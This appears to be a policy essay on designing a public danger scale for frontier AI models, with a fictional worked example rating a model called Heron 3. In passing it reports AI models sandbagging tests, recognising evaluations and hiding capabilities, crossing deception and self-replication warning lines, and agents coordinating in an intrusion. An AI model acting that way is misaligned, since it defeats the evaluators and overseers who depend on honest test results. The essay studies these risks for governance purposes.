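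Karnofsky describes a similar effect inside Anthropic. After the company published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, colleagues often reminded staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The new policy extends this to the largest decisions. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model it considers high-risk, it must document its reasoning and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. This constraint is weak while the company itself decides whether a model is high-risk and writes the justification for going ahead.

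Information alone is enough when many people can act on a warning and need to do different things. It works much less well when only one company can reduce the danger. If a model is still inside its developer's data centre, nobody else can restrict it, and the developer already has the information.

These arguments favour a mixture of automatic measures and a duty to act or explain. A finding that a company cannot rule out a danger could automatically trigger stronger security, closer monitoring and outside testing. A finding that the model *is* dangerous could require a named authority, by a fixed date, to restrict it or publish its reasons for not doing so. The main objection is that a government under pressure from industry would always publish reasons instead of acting. That could happen, but such a government would probably not have passed a law requiring an automatic pause either.

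### From "coordinated pausing" to "pacing"

AI researchers have tried to design consequences that companies could share, so that a company that declares a danger level does not simply lose to its rivals. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed that a developer whose model failed a set of danger tests would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. The paper described four versions of this scheme, based respectively on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor, and law. It cited a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

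The scheme spreads the burden of a pause, but it also gives every developer a reason to resent its rivals for being honest. It depends on tests with a clear pass or fail, which developers often lack. Regulators may also object under competition law if rivals agree to hold back products.

In 2024, Karnofsky wrote a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on "if-then commitments", which pair a capability with a response. For example, *if* a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, *then* its developer must make sure users can't easily get that help. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought this fit poorly with Karnofsky's later views. Karnofsky replied that the aim was to make companies prepare safeguards early, and that getting responsible companies to stop unilaterally was never a main goal. Either way, the 2024 idea relied on people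 being able to tell when a model had reached the specified capability.

By mid-2026, companies were asking for a way to slow down together. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company expected to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It also said a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but did not propose answers. Quartz noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing the same week, which made the timing convenient. A few days later, OpenAI called for an international organization that could slow development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

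On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, another article by Mowshowitz, which gives the full text. The signatories made up about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by one rough count, but they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, thought the petition played down the danger of extinction.

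Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be safer if everyone slowed down but each would lose by slowing down alone. Karnofsky had rejected that description in February, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If every company would prefer a joint slowdown, a reliable way for them to check on each other might be enough after a declaration. If some would rather race whatever the others do, only a law could hold them back.

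The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a set of domestic laws for the United States about a week after the petition. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options:

1. A temporary halt, enforced by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research with published results. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
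3. A rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.
4. A limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The 1% limit is very high. If three companies each ran that risk every month for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42% (1 − 0.99^54). AI Futures Project acknowledges that the figure is enormous by the standards of aviation. It offers the limit only as an illustration, in an example where assessors put the risk at full speed at 75%.

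The shares of computing power help with the dilemma because, once they are in force, an inspector has to count chips rather than decide whether a model is dangerous. Even counting chips is hard, however. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, found that basic record-keeping would not be enough to verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat, but estimated that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

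Somebody still has to decide when the rules begin. AI Futures Project would start strict limits roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI. It worries that by the time people agree a company has reached this point, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. It also expects that companies might make models underperform on tests to avoid tighter limits. Famine analysts who waited for surveys would recognize both problems. These problems are good reasons to test the inspections and modest limits before anyone has to declare an emergency.

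### Separating the finding from the response

If declaring a danger hurts the company that declares it, the obvious remedy is to have someone else make the declaration and a third party decide what to do. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) includes a version of this, with independent evaluators and a government agency that could fine developers or block releases. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the danger. The framework also suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random, so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

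This would remove the evaluator's financial stake, which is the largest distortion in the present system. The evaluator could still consider the consequences of a declaration. Credit rating agencies did not lend to Enron, the American energy company, but some of its debts would fall due early if they cut its rating below investment grade. They kept it above that line until four days before the company went bankrupt in December 2001. They may have missed the fraud, but they also knew that a downgrade could bankrupt the company. They had a conflict of interest too, since companies pay for their own ratings.

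With the older hazard scales too, separating the finding from the decision did not stop the people making the finding from foreseeing the reaction. The famine scale keeps its findings formally separate from decisions about aid, but assessments still bunched just below the 20% line. WHO's experts only advise on whether to declare an emergency, yet in 2019 they advised against declaring one over Ebola partly because they saw no benefit in it.

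Britain's terrorism system uses two scales. Analysts set the threat level, and officials set a separate "response level" for security at government sites, based on both the threat and each site's vulnerability. An analyst can therefore raise the threat level without ordering anyone to close a building. An AI evaluator could rate danger more honestly if someone else decided the response, especially if it published enough ratings for outsiders to check for bunching near a threshold.

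Separation does make it easier for everyone to avoid blame. Before the Somali famine of 2011, analysts could say they had issued 16 warnings, and donors could say nobody had declared a famine. After each warning, no rule required donors to explain why they had not sent more food.

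## Would a public danger scale for AI work, and what would it contain?

A public danger scale for AI could probably work if it gave each kind of danger its own level, but a single number for "AI danger" would mislead people. Researchers have proposed several scales, but most grade either the general outlook for AI or past harm, so a government could not use them to classify a particular new model.

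### Scales for the general outlook

The Torino scale for asteroids inspired two of the proposals. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest six colours, from white to purple. Where experts know the probability of a catastrophe over the next 100 years, it determines the colour. They do not know the probability for AI, so the colour reflects how much preventive effort they think the risk requires. Turchin and Denkenberger rate AI red, nuclear war and synthetic biology orange, natural pandemics yellow and asteroids green.

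They argue that the right amount of prevention often depends little on the exact probability. That is reasonable, since a 10% chance and a 50% chance of extinction would both justify a very large effort. But the method is circular. A minister who asked why AI deserved so much effort would hear that experts had rated it red because they thought it deserved that much effort.

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo, writing on the website Science 2.0, sketched an index from 0 to 10 that combines likelihood with severity. "Low" likelihood runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and "very high" starts at 50%. Dorigo applied the index to seven threats, including job losses, AI weapons and a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours. A threat to human survival scores 10 if its likelihood is above 1 in 10,000 and 9 if it is lower, so superintelligence can never score less than 9, however good the evidence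 that it is harmless. On the asteroid scale, by contrast, a rating can fall from 3 to 0 within a week. Dorigo calls the likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and offers the index only to start a discussion.

The Swiss business school IMD uses a clock instead, on which midnight is the point where uncontrolled AI becomes dangerous to humanity. IMD set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and moved it to 20 minutes a year later (IMD, 2025). In March 2026, it moved the clock to 18 minutes, citing a burst of new models, the spread of AI agents, military uses and weaker American regulation (IMD, 2026). The website still showed 18 minutes in early September 2026.

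According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page, a dashboard follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. Experts then judge how sophisticated AI is, how independently it can act, and how far it can affect the physical world, and they also consider regulation. IMD does not explain how it converts these judgements into minutes. At the pace of its first 18 months, the clock would reach midnight in 2028, but that date is a poor basis for planning because a minute on the clock has no fixed meaning.

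In March, IMD named coordination between AI systems as one thing that could move the clock. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, yet the clock had not moved by early September. IMD may have been waiting for its next regular update, but outsiders can't tell, because it has published no rule that would have required a change.

### Scales for incidents

Other scales grade harm after it has happened. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses MIT's records of 1,498 incidents, with severity ratings from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm. It uses the ratings only to rank incidents. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so averaging the ratings would make little sense.

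Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for deciding when an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal a model, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the assessor escalates at once, even if nobody has been hurt.
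4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach at least level 4 of 5?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The outcome is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten real cases and escalated five, including a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Two led to alerts, including an exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents, which had caused little harm but could have caused a great deal. They discarded three, but a discarded incident isn't necessarily minor, since one was the Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets, which fell under the military exclusion.

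The results also show a gap in the severity scale, because the procedure has no rule for adding up different categories of harm. In the cases of sexualized deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, several categories reached level 3 on the written definitions, but none reached level 4. Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases anyway after looking at the harm as a whole. That was probably the right result, but another team could have followed the same definitions and stopped at an alert.

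The third criterion is the most useful one for a danger scale. It copies a WHO rule that requires countries to report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. California's law is weaker on this point. Its definition of a critical safety incident, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers the theft of a model only if someone dies or is injured as a result, which may be months after the theft.

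*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, falls between the two types of scale. It has five warning levels for loss of human control over AI, starting at Level 0, where nobody has seen any sign of it in research, testing or ordinary use. Verma explained in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Reversibility is a sensible place to draw a line, but people may learn that a situation was irreversible only after they have failed to reverse it.

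### Oxford's risk tiers

The closest proposal to a scale for individual models came from a meeting of experts that the University of Oxford's AI governance centre convened in 2025. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) would place each AI system in a tier by its expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. The tiers might be "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In one example, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not.

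Developers would assess a system before training, during training, before release and after release. Because the measurements are uncertain, each tier would have a safety buffer that puts borderline systems in the higher tier. More severe tiers would have larger buffers. Where assessors can't estimate a probability, they would use written scenarios, and where those fail too, they would judge the system by its capabilities. Caputo and colleagues expect numbers to work best for cyberattacks, because small ones are common and organizations already report them.

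| Proposal | What it grades | Harm so far or danger ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turchin and Denkenberger's colours | A whole class of risk | Danger ahead |
| Dorigo's index | Seven threats from AI | Mostly danger ahead |
| IMD's clock | AI and its regulation in general | Danger ahead |
| Oxford's tiers | One AI system | Danger ahead |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' warning levels | Signs that people are losing control | Both |
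| MIT's severity ratings | One incident | Harm so far |
| Gomez and colleagues' procedure | One incident or a group of them | Mostly harm so far |

Of these, only Oxford's tiers could have classified OpenAI's Astra in August 2026, before the public had used it. But the tiers are still an outline, with no agreed numbers and no institution to apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found similar gaps in OpenAI's June proposals for regulation, in which the methods of measurement, the thresholds and the assessors were far less developed than the rest.

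### Several unrelated dangers

Hunger, malnutrition and death are stages of one process, so famine analysts can reasonably combine them in a single phase. AI's dangers aren't linked in this way. A model's skill at breaking into computers is weak evidence of whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The two threats also differ for defenders. War on the Rocks, a security magazine, points out that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and organizations have better-developed ways to share information about them.

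An assessor can deal with this by giving each danger its own level, which shows differences that a single grade would hide. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did so for seven risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), with a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. No model it tested crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deception and scheming.

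Separate levels do leave out how dangers combine. A model that hacks well and also tries to evade its developer's controls is more dangerous than a model with only one of those traits, because it could use its hacking skill to escape. Assessors have no formula for this combination, but they can describe it in words. The objection therefore rules out a single number for AI danger but not a set of levels.

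### Secret evidence

AI companies control the evidence about their unreleased models more tightly than any government controls the evidence of hunger. Gomez and colleagues add that developers are often the only people who can see a hazard early, and that they have the least incentive to report it. Developers usually can't see the resulting harm, and the people who can see it don't know what caused it.

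Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to keep outside evaluators on site permanently, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman soon followed. Evaluators on site could catch problems that a test shortly before release would miss. But METR's assessment of Anthropic, published after that promise, was heavily redacted, so on-site access does not guarantee that evaluators can publish what they find.

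Even full access to companies would not reveal everything. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, note that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them. The objection still holds for unreleased models until a law requires access.

### Too few catastrophes to count

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of storms, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes, so expert estimates differ widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Tang quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, as putting it above 10% within a decade. Forecasters in an earlier tournament estimated about 3% for the whole century. The lowest estimate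 covers the longest stated period, so different time frames can't explain the gap.

Asking more experts produces a steadier average but not necessarily a more accurate one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Each could see the others' reasons and revise their own answers. Without new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

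1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

The risks overlap, so the panel's answers do not imply 85%. But the calculation is a good reason not to copy such figures onto an official scale. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The average for "dangerous capabilities" was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average belief, which could still be far from the truth.

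Nuclear regulators also have few disasters to learn from, so they count precursors instead. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes a rule that American nuclear operators must report many faults that came nowhere near causing harm. In 2024, one reported that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. Engineers can use the many recorded failures of pumps and valves to estimate the chance of a more serious accident. AI could eventually have a record like this, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

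An assessor can also estimate the probability of a result that later tests can check, such as whether a model can break into more than half of the systems on a list. The lack of past catastrophes is not a problem for these estimates, but it remains one for any level defined by the probability of catastrophe, which would include the upper Oxford tiers.

### Definitions that age

Sidhu and colleagues point out that a system for classifying AI incidents by technology, if written before the transformer (the design behind today's language models), would now put most of them under "other". OpenAI's definition of Critical could also become outdated. If software makers use AI to fix flaws in their products, a system that counts as "hardened" in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028.

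Definitions last longer when they refer to effects, such as how many people a weapon could kill or how much time and money a break-in takes. When a definition has to change, assessors can rate a few models under both the old and new definitions so that readers can compare the two versions. The older systems have continued through similar changes. IPC renamed one of its evidence grades in 2022, and WHO replaced its pandemic phases in 2013.

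But a correct rating can also become outdated even if the model and the definition stay the same. Caputo and colleagues give the examples of someone finding a new way around a model's safeguards and a skilled criminal group appearing. A rating for AI therefore needs an expiry date, and someone has to pay for the next round of tests. A scale whose definitions age is still possible, but expensive to run.

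### Models that respond to the test

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested, so they could hide evidence of how dangerous they are. A developer may also train a model to do well on the tests that regulators use. The people running the older systems have had to deal with governments that hide evidence, but not with hazards that could hide it themselves.

Testers have some partial remedies, such as looking for signs in a model's written reasoning that it suspects a test, making the test resemble ordinary work, or training a copy of the model on the task so that holding back becomes harder. None of these proves that a model that behaved well in testing will behave well with other users.

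This is the most serious objection, but it applies mainly to low ratings, because a successful attack proves that the model has the dangerous ability, whatever it suspected about the test. A public scale's high ratings could therefore be fairly reliable even if its low ratings are not.

### Advertising to attackers

Criminals can also use a public finding that a model can break into hardened systems to choose which model to rent or steal. This probably matters little for most commercial models, because companies already advertise what their products can do and attackers can try them. Defenders are likely to gain more than attackers, since many defenders do not follow AI closely. The assessor can also publish the level without the method, as OpenAI did when it withheld the names of the products that Astra had attacked.

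Open-weight models are a harder case because an attacker only has to download one. If the weights are not yet public, the assessor can warn the developer first. If the weights are already public, the assessor can give defenders a few days' notice before telling everyone else. Biological weapons are harder still, because defenders can't patch a human body as they would software. Whatever the format, the assessor may have to withhold most of the evidence, even though readers need to see evidence to trust the grade.

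### A worked example

The following example is fictional, including the model (Heron 3), its developer, the assessment board and the figures. No government or company has adopted this format.

For each danger, the board has published a watch line that gives early warning and a danger line above which a model could contribute directly to a catastrophe. The board rates each model with its safeguards switched off.

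#### Illustration: classification of Heron 3, 22 March 2027

| Danger | Level | Evidence grade | Probability that it is above the danger line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | Above the danger line | Reasonable, with outside evidence | 80–95% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Danger line not ruled out (a precaution, not a finding) | Preliminary | 10–40% |
| Automated AI research | Above the watch line | Reasonable, from the company only | 5–20% |
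| Escape from human control | Not classified | Too little evidence | No estimate |

| Part of the page | Entry | Older system it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate levels | One for each danger | WHO's separate ratings of Ebola risk for the affected countries, the region and the world |
| Evidence grade | Part of every finding | Famine scale |
| Probability | A range, in numbers | Climate panel |
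| "Not classified" | Used for escape from control | Famine scale, as in North Gaza in 2025 |
| Period of validity | Until 22 June 2027, or until the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools | Famine scale's stated periods; WHO's three-month recommendations |
| Dissenting views | Two of nine members would put cyberattack below the danger line because the test list is mostly office software. One would put biological weapons above it. | Famine scale's minority views |
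| Conditions for lowering a level | Cyberattack: two outside teams show that a faulty setup caused the successes. Biological weapons: a trial due in May finds that the model gives novices no meaningful help. | Famine scale's 2026 warning for Baidoa, which named the event that would cause a famine |
| Withheld | Names of the systems attacked, until their makers have fixed them | Britain's terrorism threat level |
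| Response | The regulator decides separately, by 5 April | Britain's separate "response level" |

A model crosses the danger line for cyberattack if it can break into more than half of a published list of hardened systems without human help. In automated tests, Heron 3 broke into 12 of 19 systems that the board picked at random from the list. The coin-toss calculation used for the invented companies A and B gives a probability of about 87% that Heron 3 is above the line. The board widened this to 80–95% because an outside team using different tools got slightly different results. As a second kind of evidence, experts supervised a successful attack on a browser.

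The range for biological weapons is much less certain because it rests on opinion. The nine members wrote down their estimates before discussing them, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise climate authors to do, and the range covers all nine. The trial in May will test it. Until then, even the lowest estimate is high enough to justify precautions if a missed alarm would be more than nine times as bad as a false one.

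On automated research, the company's figures suggest that AI has made its work 1.6 times as fast, which is above the watch line of 1.5 but below the danger line of 2. On escape from control, Heron 3 behaved well in every test, but in 31% of them it wrote that it might be in a test, so the board could not be reassured by the good behaviour. "Not classified" is the accurate entry, although a hurried reader might take it to mean "no danger".

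Better safeguards could change the regulator's response, but they would not lower the cyberattack level, because the board rates the model without them. If the developer retrained the model to remove the capability, the board would issue a new page for the new version. If the tests turned out to be faulty, it would mark the old page as corrected. Recording these two cases differently would avoid the confusion that followed IPC's change to Gaza's level in December 2025.

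News reports would probably shorten all this to "Heron 3 is above the danger line", so the board should put the danger and the evidence grade in its first sentence. The board also needs to remove levels when they expire. If nobody has retested Heron 3 by 22 June, the board should replace the level on the page with "expired", so that an old warning doesn't stay up for years as the American orange alert did.
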